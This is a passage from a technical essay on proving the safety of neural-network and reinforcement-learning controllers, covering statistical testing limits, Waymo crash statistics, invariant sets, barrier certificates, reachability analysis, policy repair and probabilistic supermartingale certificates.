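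A prior belief can make up for missing tests only if it is already very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, engineers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand, so they would essentially have to believe that the system met that target before they tested it. A good record with earlier projects does not justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

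### The conservative Bayesian reply

The argument so far treats a controller as a black box, but its engineers usually know a lot about it before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for using some of this knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates. Few people have such detailed beliefs, and the details they invent can decide the result when a test produces no failures. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε", and for the lowest rate that is physically plausible. Of all the priors that fit these statements, they use the one that gives the least favourable result.

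Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate per mile is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. After n miles without failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The resulting confidence in b is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

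Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than that. Reaching 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver then takes 69 million miles without a death, whereas the rule of three gives 275 million. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), compares the same two figures. The study's method can also be stricter than the others. It requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as they do in an example where the cars cause 43 deaths during testing.

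This is an improvement, but it doesn't bring the highest requirements within reach. An assessor who starts with the same 90% confidence that a controller is 100 times better than required would still need about 750 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years at one plant, to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the assessor started with 95% confidence, the formula would require no testing. The value of the result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the prior confidence is justified, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

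They suggest basing the prior on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults. That history hardly exists for learned controllers. A simple safety component that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop, may be a better source for the prior. Littlewood calculates the risk for a nuclear protection system with a complex primary part and a simple backup. If the primary part fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This assumes that a failure of the primary part and a flaw in the backup are independent, which is easier to defend than assuming that two complex programs never fail on the same difficult input.

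Testing can support a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands for a protection system because the system acts only on demand. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in that rate requires 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Simulating 46,000 emergencies is much easier than running a continuous controller for thousands of years.

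### Driving, where testing shows more

The same arithmetic once looked as discouraging for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. They also noted that reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

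Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected far more evidence than that. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. At these rates, Waymo's cars would have about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance and human drivers more than 1,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

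Waymo raised the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, but without this correction its cars would still have had roughly 74% fewer injury crashes. The analysis covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study of about 50 million driverless miles by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found fewer crashes than with human drivers.

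This is strong evidence that the service as a whole causes fewer injuries than the driving it replaces. The service includes the cars, their software, the choice of streets and the staff who advise the cars remotely, so the record does not measure the safety of a learned component alone. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths.

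Testing that works for driving may not work for machines with stricter requirements. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's record amounts to about 11 million hours, with about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes per hour. That rate is slightly worse than the limit for the lowest IEC 61508 band and 17,000 times the aircraft figure. Driving is easier to assess because people already tolerate a fairly high crash rate, and because thousands of similar cars can gather experience at once. A single chemical plant has neither advantage. Waymo's evidence also came from operating the service, so it could not have informed the original decision to remove the human drivers. More generally, Littlewood points out that a system can be extremely reliable before anyone can demonstrate it.

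Waymo's figures combine many software releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave less data for each. The company approves new releases through a separate safety process and uses the crash record to check afterwards that the process works. If each release counted as a new system, as Littlewood recommends after a fix, the record would restart at zero with each one.

For common events, that would not matter much. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. Over 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, compared with three or four at Waymo's current rate. A few weeks of driving could therefore show whether a new release was still much safer than human drivers. But the release would injure people at the current rate or a higher one while the company found out, and deaths are too rare to measure in any realistic interval between updates.

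Zhao and colleagues let an assessor count some of the old version's record if the assessor can justify a belief about how the new version's failure rate relates to the old one's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that strong prior confidence can reduce testing to a feasible amount, but says each software version still needs some road testing.

### What training itself can guarantee

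Testing an existing policy and learning a new one from data face similar limits. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no finite amount of interaction can guarantee a near-optimal policy for a requirement over unlimited time unless the learner knows something about its environment in advance. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a notation for requirements such as "the pole always stays up" or "the car eventually reaches the goal".

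Their example has two possible environments and three states: a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q. Neither h nor q leads back to g. In the first environment, action A moves the system from g to h with probability p, and action B moves it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the system stays in g. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The requirement is never to reach q. In either environment, repeating the action that can lead to h forever is certain to meet this requirement, and repeating the other action is certain to violate it eventually.

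The learner can try the actions N times before it commits to a policy. If the system moves even once, the learner knows which environment it is in. But with probability (1 − p)ᴺ the system never moves, and then both environments look exactly the same. The learner can only guess, and however it guesses, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Its overall chance of ending up with a bad policy there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

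N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

tries. For δ = 5%, this is about 2.3/p, close to the 3/p of the rule of three and for much the same reason. If p is one in a million, the learner needs 2.3 million tries, and if p is one in a billion, 2.3 billion. Since it does not know p, it cannot tell when it has tried often enough. After any number of uneventful tries N, p could still be 1/(100N), in which case a learner would see nothing 99% of the time.

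A time limit removes the difficulty. If p is one in a million and the policy has to avoid q for only 100 steps, choosing the wrong action leads to q with a probability of only 0.01%, so a wrong guess barely matters. Without a time limit, the same guess makes failure certain. More generally, the theorem shows that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability, from a reasonable number of samples in any environment, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met the requirement. This condition holds for "safe for 100 steps" but not for "always safe". The result applies even if the learner can restart a simulator in any state, as long as it cannot read the simulator's probabilities.

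Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the example. The algorithms eventually learned good policies for each value of p, but the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible environment, but it does not imply that learned policies are usually unsafe. Engineers often know something about their environment. If they knew that every possible transition had a probability of at least 0.001, about 2,300 tries would be enough in the example. Knowing how long the system takes to settle into a steady pattern can also restore a guarantee. Either fact may be hard to establish for a real plant, where the dangerous events are often the rarest. Formal verification instead assumes that the model and the limits on disturbances are correct. An algorithm can then examine a rare transition without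 waiting for it to happen.

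## How a proof can cover unlimited time

A proof can cover unlimited time by using an invariant set that contains every possible starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the set, one step of the closed loop must keep the system in the set under every permitted disturbance. The same argument then applies to every later step, as with the vancomycin doses. Lechner and colleagues call such a set a *safe positive invariant*.

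Only the last condition involves motion, and it concerns a single step. The proof therefore has to cover only one step instead of infinitely many, although it must still do so for infinitely many states. Every safe system has at least one such set, because the set of states it can reach meets all the conditions. The hard part is finding one with a description simple enough for an algorithm to check.

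### A worked example

Suppose x is the difference between the temperature of a tank and its target. At each step it changes according to

x′ = 1.1x + u + d,

where x′ is the next value, u is the action and d is a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. Without control, any difference grows by 10% a step. The policy is u = −0.4x, but the heater and cooler have limited power, so u always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The safe set is all x between −5 and 5.

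While x is between −1.25 and 1.25, the power limit has no effect and the equation simplifies to x′ = 0.7x + d. If x is between −1 and 1, the next value is at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 in size. This calculation alone proves that the interval [−1, 1] is invariant, so a system that starts there stays safe forever.

A larger interval is also invariant. Above 1.25 the action stays at −0.5, and the worst disturbance gives x′ = 1.1x − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.1x − 0.3. This equals 3 when x = 3 and is greater than x for any higher x. The same holds for negative values, so [−3, 3] is the largest invariant interval. No other policy with the same power limit could protect the states beyond it, because this policy already uses full power there.

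Now suppose the system starts at 3.01. Under the worst disturbance, its distance above 3 grows by 10% a step, to 0.01 × 1.1ᵗ after t steps. After 50 steps x is at most 4.17, so this start passes a check of every possible 50-step run. But x can reach 4.89 after 55 steps and 5.08, which is unsafe, after 56. A longer check would reject this start, but a system that starts at 3.000001 can't become unsafe before step 153. For every finite horizon, some start just above 3 passes the check but can become unsafe later.

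Random testing would almost certainly miss the problem too. With no disturbance, x falls from 3.01 to 2.81 in one step and then returns towards zero. It reaches 5 only if the disturbance stays very close to 0.2 for dozens of steps in a row. A simulator that draws each disturbance independently would practically never produce such a run, but a heatwave or a miscalibrated sensor could.

If the plant ages and 1.1 becomes 1.2, the interval [−3, 3] is no longer invariant. If the disturbance has no hard limit, a certificate can at best bound the probability of failure.

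### Barrier certificates

With several state variables, an invariant set can have a complicated shape. A convenient way to describe it is a function B that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. B is a *barrier certificate* if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every next state x′ that the policy and a permitted disturbance can produce.

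These conditions imply safety for unlimited time. For any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the closed loop, condition 1 gives B(x₀) ≤ 0. Whenever B(xₜ) ≤ 0, condition 3 gives B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0, so by induction B(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t. By condition 2, no unsafe state has B ≤ 0, so the run never enters one.

In the worked example, B(x) = x² − 9 is a barrier certificate for any start between −3 and 3. Its value can rise during a run, for instance from −9 to −8.96 when x moves from 0 to 0.2. The proof still holds because it only requires B to stay at or below zero.

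The safe set itself often can't replace B because it is not invariant. A tank at x = 5 is safe, but one step later it may be at 5.2, which is unsafe. Engineers can still attempt a proof without B by using *k-induction*, which looks at several steps at once. Amir and colleagues used it on the network controller Aurora. It checks that the first k steps from any starting state are safe, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe one. If this fails, the algorithm tries again with a larger k.

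For the tank, k-induction on the safe set fails for every k, because a run that starts just above 3 can pass through k safe states and then become unsafe. The check fails even if the system always starts near zero and can never get above 3, since its second part covers runs from every safe state. The algorithm has to show that the system can't reach states above 3, which requires finding an invariant set.

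### Computing reachable states until nothing new appears

One way to find an invariant set, used by Bacci and colleagues, is to begin with the set of starting states, X₀, and enclose the states reachable at each later step in sets X₁, X₂ and so on. If a new set contains an unsafe state, the computation stops without determining whether the policy is safe. If a new set lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is invariant and the policy is safe for runs of any length. The computation may also never stop.

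The enclosures have to be somewhat loose for this to work. Suppose the tank starts between −0.1 and 0.1. The exact reachable intervals extend to 0.27, 0.389, 0.472 and so on, approaching two thirds without reaching it. Each interval is larger than the last, so the stopping test never succeeds. Rounding outward to the next tenth after each step gives upper limits of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so the test succeeds at the fifth step. Rounding outward to the next multiple of ten would immediately include unsafe states.

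Bacci and colleagues control the looseness with a *template*, a list of directions in which to measure a set. They find how far the set extends in each direction and enclose it in the polyhedron with those limits. If the directions run both ways along each variable, the result is a rectangle, or a box in higher dimensions. Octagons also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables. A custom template can have fewer directions, but it sets no limit in the directions it omits.

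To find each limit, the algorithm solves an optimisation problem: of all the states the loop could reach in one step, which lies furthest in this direction? The policy makes this hard. Its hidden units are *ReLUs*, each of which outputs its weighted input s if s is positive, and zero otherwise. The algorithm represents this choice with a variable q that must be 0 or 1, and requires

0 ≤ z − s ≤ Mq and 0 ≤ z ≤ M(1 − q),

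where z is the unit's output and M is a number larger than any value in the network. If q = 0, the constraints force z to equal s. If q = 1, they force z to be zero and allow only inputs s that are zero or negative. Further constraints require the output for the chosen action to be at least as high as the output for any other, and describe how that action moves the plant. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist. The algorithm solves one for each direction, each action and each polyhedron in the current set.

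The result for cruise control depended on the choice of template. Boxes led to the false crash described earlier because they record the range of each car's position separately. A box therefore includes the case where the lead car is as far back as it can be and the following car is as far forward as it can be, even if the two never occur in the same run.

Octagons include the difference between the two cars' positions, so they track the gap and avoid the false crash. But they also record how far along the road each car is. Because the cars never stop driving, every new set lies further along the road than all the earlier ones, and the stopping test cannot succeed. Bacci and colleagues then designed a template with limits on the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration. This template ignores position, so a 40-metre gap is treated the same at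 the first kilometre as at the hundredth, and the stopping test could succeed.

They gave each policy 300 seconds on a four-core computer. The averages below cover only the successful proofs.

| Task | Policies proved safe | Steps until nothing new appeared | Polyhedra in the final set | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
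| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Pole balancing, 0.001 s per step | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Pole balancing, 0.02 s per step | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

For cruise control, following the loop for an average of 467 steps, or 47 seconds of driving, was enough to prove safety for unlimited time. The pole-balancing proofs needed only 0.03 to 2 seconds of motion. Their template ignores the cart's position, so they guarantee that the pole never tilts more than 12 degrees but don't limit how far the cart rolls.

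A policy without a proof after 300 seconds may still be safe, which matters most for the cruise-control policies with sensor errors. Bacci and colleagues could prove safety for only a few of these, so their statement that only a few "retained safety" goes further than their experiment shows. To find out how many of the other 17 can crash, someone would have to search for actual crashes.

The published starting states for cruise control also cannot be quite right. They include one in which the following car is 30 metres behind the lead car and travelling 8 metres per second faster. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the following car would gain about 32 metres on the lead car before their speeds matched, so no policy could be safe from that state. The program presumably used slightly different values. The counts are still a useful measure of how well the method works, but it is unclear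 exactly which starting states the proofs cover.

### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

Bacci and colleagues had to design their templates by hand, which takes insight into each plant. Lechner and colleagues instead train a second neural network, g, as the certificate. It maps each state x to a number, and the states with g(x) ≥ 0 form the candidate for an invariant set. Training begins with samples of initial states, where g should be positive or zero, and of unsafe states, where it should be negative.

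A solver then looks for a state that breaks one of three requirements:

- No step of the loop leads from inside the candidate set to outside it.
- Every starting state is inside.
- Every unsafe state is outside.

If the solver finds such a state, the algorithm adds it to the training data, trains g further and checks again. A violation of the first requirement is a pair of states, x inside the set and x′ outside it. The mistake could be that the set includes x or that it excludes x′. The training penalty is a product of two terms, one for each possible correction, so it falls to zero when either correction is made.

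The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation exists. The proof's validity does not depend on how well g was trained, because the final check covers every state. A badly trained g makes the loop take longer, but it cannot produce a false proof as long as the solver is correct.

Lechner and colleagues tested this method on three simple systems with two or three state variables, using two policies for each. The policies had random weights, as described earlier, and each proof covers every combination of weights within a certain range. The method succeeded for one of the six policies without retraining on counterexamples, for four with retraining, and for all six with retraining when the initial data also included random states labelled by simulating runs from them. Those six proofs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. When time runs out, the published algorithm returns "unsafe",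 which means only that it found no certificate. Lechner and colleagues leave a method for proving that a policy is unsafe to future work.

The choice of counterexamples greatly affects speed. Because the exact solver is slow, newer methods first look for violations with a faster search and call the solver only when that search finds none. A common search starts from a state and moves it step by step in the direction that makes the violation worse. This explores only a small neighbourhood and may miss violations elsewhere, which the solver then has to find one at a time.

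In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) look for whole regions of violations instead. They sample the state space, test which states violate the conditions, and train decision trees to divide the space into boxes where most states violate the conditions and boxes where most satisfy them. They then draw many counterexamples from the first kind of box. The trees can be wrong without affecting the proof because an exact solver still performs the final check.

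For a robot arm with six state variables, the new search took 29 minutes on average, compared with over two hours for the older one. The certified set covered 70% of the states from which the arm seemed to be safe, up from 49%. For a model racing car with four state variables, the older search never produced a certificate within 150 minutes, while the new one took 29 minutes and covered 62%. For pole balancing, both methods covered about 45%. The safe region there has curved edges, which boxes fit poorly.

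A low percentage limits a certificate's practical use, because the proof gives no guarantee for starts outside the certified set, even if most of them are harmless. The real coverage may be somewhat higher than these figures, because Clement and colleagues counted a state as safe if a simulated run from it had no violation for 100 steps, and some of those runs could have failed later, like the tank that starts at 3.01. The researchers also certified a conventional controller, written as a small network, and used another network to represent the plant. Their results are therefore evidence that certificates can be learned for systems of this size, but not that policies trained by reinforcement learning are equally easy to certify.

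### Repairing a policy that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the policy, but retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead change only the actions that prevent a proof. Their method, ReachECO, works on policies that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. Such a policy is easier to verify than an ordinary network because each cell has only one action to check.

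ReachECO computes reachable sets forward in time, as Bacci and colleagues do. When a set includes an unsafe state, the algorithm looks for a different action in the cells concerned. If no action helps, the mistake was made earlier, so the algorithm goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then goes back another step and looks for one that keeps it safe for three, and so on. It also records states from which it has shown that no available action can prevent a failure. In the tank example, these would be the states above 3 and below −3.

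Each successful search produces a constraint on the policy. Two constraints may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferring actions close to the original ones. The algorithm then repeats the forward computation from the first step that the changes affect. It finishes with a policy proved safe for a chosen number of steps, a policy proved safe for unlimited time, or no verdict.

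Kresse and colleagues repaired all five of their cruise-control policies and proved each one safe for unlimited time. With full braking as the only alternative action, repair and verification took about 19 seconds and changed roughly 13% of the policy's behaviour. When they supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the time fell to about two seconds. Repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. They also trained the original policies for another 200,000 steps with a method that penalises safety violations, but none of the resulting policies was safe in every test run.

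In a different driving task, a policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed the policy's actions in 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the original actions there may have been dangerous, or may only have looked dangerous because the enclosures were too loose. An operator who accepts such a repair gets a proof, but may lose a little performance by replacing actions that were already safe.

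### Training for a proof of fixed length

Invariant sets are hard to find for complicated systems, so some researchers prove safety only over a finite horizon. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train policies that a verifier can prove safe for the first K steps. They start with one step and gradually lengthen the horizon. At each stage, they penalise the policy if the enclosure of its reachable states overlaps the unsafe set. They also record regions that came close to failing at earlier stages, so that the policy does not become unsafe there later. If one policy cannot cover all the starting states, they train separate ones for the remaining regions.

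| Task | Steps proved by Wu and colleagues | Steps proved for the best other method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeping to a lane | 80 | 8 |
| Driving around moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

This is a large improvement, and in most tasks it reduced reward only slightly. The exception was lane keeping, where the average reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. The policies also had no failures in ten million 500-step test episodes, each from a sampled starting state. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate of at most about 3 in 10 million for starting states sampled the same way.

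For a flight of 500 steps, a proof for the first 50 and a test record this good may be enough. For continuous operation, they don't rule out a later failure, just as every run of the tank passed the 50-step check but some could still fail at step 56. Wu and colleagues concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than invariance, but argue that invariance has been extremely hard to prove for all but the simplest systems. More recent work has weakened that argument for systems with up to about six state variables, but it still seems right for their 12-variable drone.

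### How far the methods reach now

The best overview of closed-loop verification is a yearly comparison of tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools and 12 benchmark systems. All the requirements have finite horizons, from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants have up to 12 state variables. Most of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller, and only a few by reinforcement learning.

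In one 12-variable benchmark, a drone must rise to a given height and stay there within a five-second window. A tool called CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for a range of starting states a hundred times narrower in each variable.

Systems with few variables can also be hard to verify. A spacecraft docking benchmark has four state variables and simple physics, but no tool proved it as originally specified. Its controller came from reinforcement learning, and its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the sets it computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

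| System | State variables | Horizon | Result and time |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Cruise control, Kresse and colleagues | 2 | Unlimited | Repaired and proved in about 19 s |
| Robot arm, Clement and colleagues | 6 | Unlimited | Certificate trained and proved in about 29 min |
| Drone, Sasaki and colleagues | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s by the fastest tool |
| Spacecraft docking, Sasaki and colleagues | 4 | 40 s | Not proved by any tool |

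Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. The 2026 comparison reused all 12 systems from 2025, and essentially the same cases were proved, disproved or left undecided. The main change was speed. JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Tools can handle much larger networks when they analyse a single pass through the network alone, rather than a controller in a loop. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest with questions of this kind in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmarks include image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights, and a tool has at most six hours to answer all the questions in one benchmark.

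The main condition for a certificate concerns a single step. If networks represent the certificate, the policy and the plant, an algorithm can join them into one larger network and check whether any input inside the set produces an output outside it. Clement and colleagues did this with α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, and obtained certificates for a pendulum. Better tools for verifying single networks could therefore directly extend proofs over unlimited time, whereas a proof over many steps must also handle the errors that build up between steps.

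The contest also exposed a subtler problem with rounding. Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round every result. Earlier rules allowed small numerical errors, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could produce a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues say that cases very close to the boundary remain ambiguous. An invariant set with no margin is also vulnerable to rounding. In the tank example, the worst step from 3 leads back to exactly 3, so the smallest rounding error could break the proof. The interval [−1, 1] leaves a margin of 0.1.

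### Why the cost grows

The network is the first reason the check can take so much computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the cruise-control policy's 128 hidden units have 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers avoid checking most of them by first calculating outer limits on the network's output, which is quick, and splitting the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to give an answer. This often works well, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Certificates add more work because the check has to include the certificate network twice, once for the current state and once for the next.

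The difficulty also grows with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two variables, a trillion for six and 10²⁴ for twelve. Methods that work with large sets don't need such a grid, but they often have to split the starting states when their enclosures become too loose, and the number of pieces multiplies in the same way. A finite-horizon check can start from a small region and follow the system from there. Using an invariant set is harder in this respect, because the one-step condition has to hold throughout the set, which may be much larger.

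The number of steps is a third thing that makes finite-horizon proofs difficult. Following a loop for k steps is like analysing a network k times as deep, as Wu and colleagues explain, and the enclosures become looser with depth. Frequent control makes this worse, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest it as one reason most tools failed on pole balancing. The controller in that task acts 50 times a second and the requirement covers ten seconds, which means 500 passes through the network. An invariant set removes this difficulty, but someone has to find the set first, and no algorithm can do so for every safe system.

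Training can make a policy much faster to verify without making it smaller. One benchmark in the 2026 comparison has two controllers of the same size for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. One came from standard reinforcement learning, and the other from set-based training, the approach of Wendl and colleagues described earlier. CORA verified the first controller in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

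## Guarantees when disturbances are random

An invariant set protects against the worst possible sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. This can be too strict. For example, it rules out the tank that starts at 3.01, although independent disturbances would almost never make that tank unsafe. When engineers know how likely each disturbance is, they can instead prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. For some systems this bound holds for unlimited time, but it depends on the assumed probabilities as well as the model of the plant.

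### A score that does not rise on average

The usual certificate for random disturbances is a *supermartingale*, a score that does not rise on average. Every state scores at least 0, and every unsafe state scores at least 1. From every safe state, the average score after the next step, weighted by the probability of each disturbance, must be no higher than the current score. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to compute such scores for learned policies with noisy sensors.

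By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches a level L is at most B(x₀)/L, where x₀ is the starting state. A gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow and never plays a game with favourable odds therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

We can see why by freezing the score when it first reaches L. The frozen score still does not rise on average, so its average after n steps is at most B(x₀). Let q be the chance that the score has reached L by then. Runs that have reached L contribute at least qL to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so qL ≤ B(x₀). This bound on q is the same for every n, so it also holds over unlimited time.

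If the score starts at 0.01 and unsafe states score at least 1, the chance of ever failing is at most 1%. Any constant risk per step would make failure certain, as noted earlier, so the risk in such a system has to shrink quickly enough as it runs. This can happen, for instance, because most runs settle in states from which failure is impossible.

### Scores that may rise slightly

A score is easier to find if its average may rise by up to c at each step. The chance of failing within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT, again with an unsafe level of 1. The proof adds the unused allowance, c(T − t), to the score at step t. The allowance shrinks by c at every step, which offsets the score's average rise, so the total does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then bounds the chance of failure by the total's starting value, B(x₀) + cT.

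Suppose the starting score is 0.01 and c is one in a million. A controller that acts every 15 minutes takes 35,040 steps in a year, which brings the limit to 4.5%. After 990,000 steps the limit reaches 100% and is useless. Those steps take about 28 years for this controller, but 27.5 hours for one that acts ten times a second.

A compromise is to let the score rise by up to c in a single step, provided that it does not rise on average over any k steps. Zhi and colleagues prove that the chance of ever failing is then at most kB(x₀) + k(k − 1)c/2. With k = 10 and the same numbers, the bound is about 10%, ten times the original 1%, but it still holds for unlimited time.

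A wrong probability distribution can have the same effect as c. If real disturbances raise the score by a millionth per step while the model predicts no rise, the true limit after a year is 4.5%, not the 1% that was proved to hold for ever. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) handles distributions that depend on an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, by adding that quantity to the state as a variable that never changes. The certificate must then work for every value in a given range. The paper tests this method on random walks, which are much simpler than an industrial plant.

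The average must also be right given everything that has happened so far. If one hot day makes another more likely, engineers have to include recent weather in the state, which makes the certificate harder to find.

### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, which gives disturbances of any size a positive probability. If such noise is added to the state at every step, no policy can keep the system in a bounded safe set forever.

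Suppose the tank, which is safe between −5 and 5, has a heater and cooler with unlimited power. The best a policy can do is bring the temperature exactly to its target before each disturbance arrives. The tank still becomes unsafe if a disturbance is larger than 5 in either direction. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, this happens with a probability p of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Every other policy has at least this risk, so the chance of staying safe for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for linear systems and offers only finite-horizon guarantees when noise is unbounded.

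Even if failure is certain eventually, it may be too remote to matter. When the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy has an even chance of failing within 1.2 million steps, or about 34 years at one step every 15 minutes. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the probability of failure per step is 1.5 × 10⁻²³, and the average time to failure is far longer than the age of the universe. A finite-horizon bound is then more informative than the fact that the policy will eventually fail.

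Unlimited noise does not rule out every infinite-horizon guarantee, because it may have less effect in some states or act only through the controller. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) proves that a system reaches a target region and stays there with a given probability, but it assumes that the noise vanishes at the target's resting point. This assumption holds for a disturbance proportional to the distance from the target, but not for a chemical plant, where changing weather disturbs the temperature even when it is exactly right.

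### An all-or-nothing result for bounded disturbances

When disturbances have a firm limit, a guarantee for unlimited time is possible only if an invariant set exists. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that some state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set. Their theorem assumes that:

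- the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance;
- the safe set and the set of possible disturbances are compact, meaning bounded and including their own edges;
- disturbances are independent and have the same distribution at every step;
- for every disturbance in the set, there is a positive probability of one arbitrarily close to it.

A neural network whose output varies smoothly meets the first condition, but the cruise controller that switches between accelerating and braking does not, because its action changes abruptly.

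If a robust invariant set exists, its states are safe forever, so only the other direction needs a proof. Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and let m be its highest value, which must be positive. The assumptions ensure that at least one state has this value. At such a state, V equals its average over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero. No state has a value above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state also has value m with probability one. The system therefore stays among these states and never becomes unsafe, so m is 1.

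We still need to show that no permitted disturbance, however rare, takes the system out of this set. If one did, similar disturbances would too, by continuity. Together these disturbances have positive probability, which contradicts the fact that the system leaves the set with probability zero.

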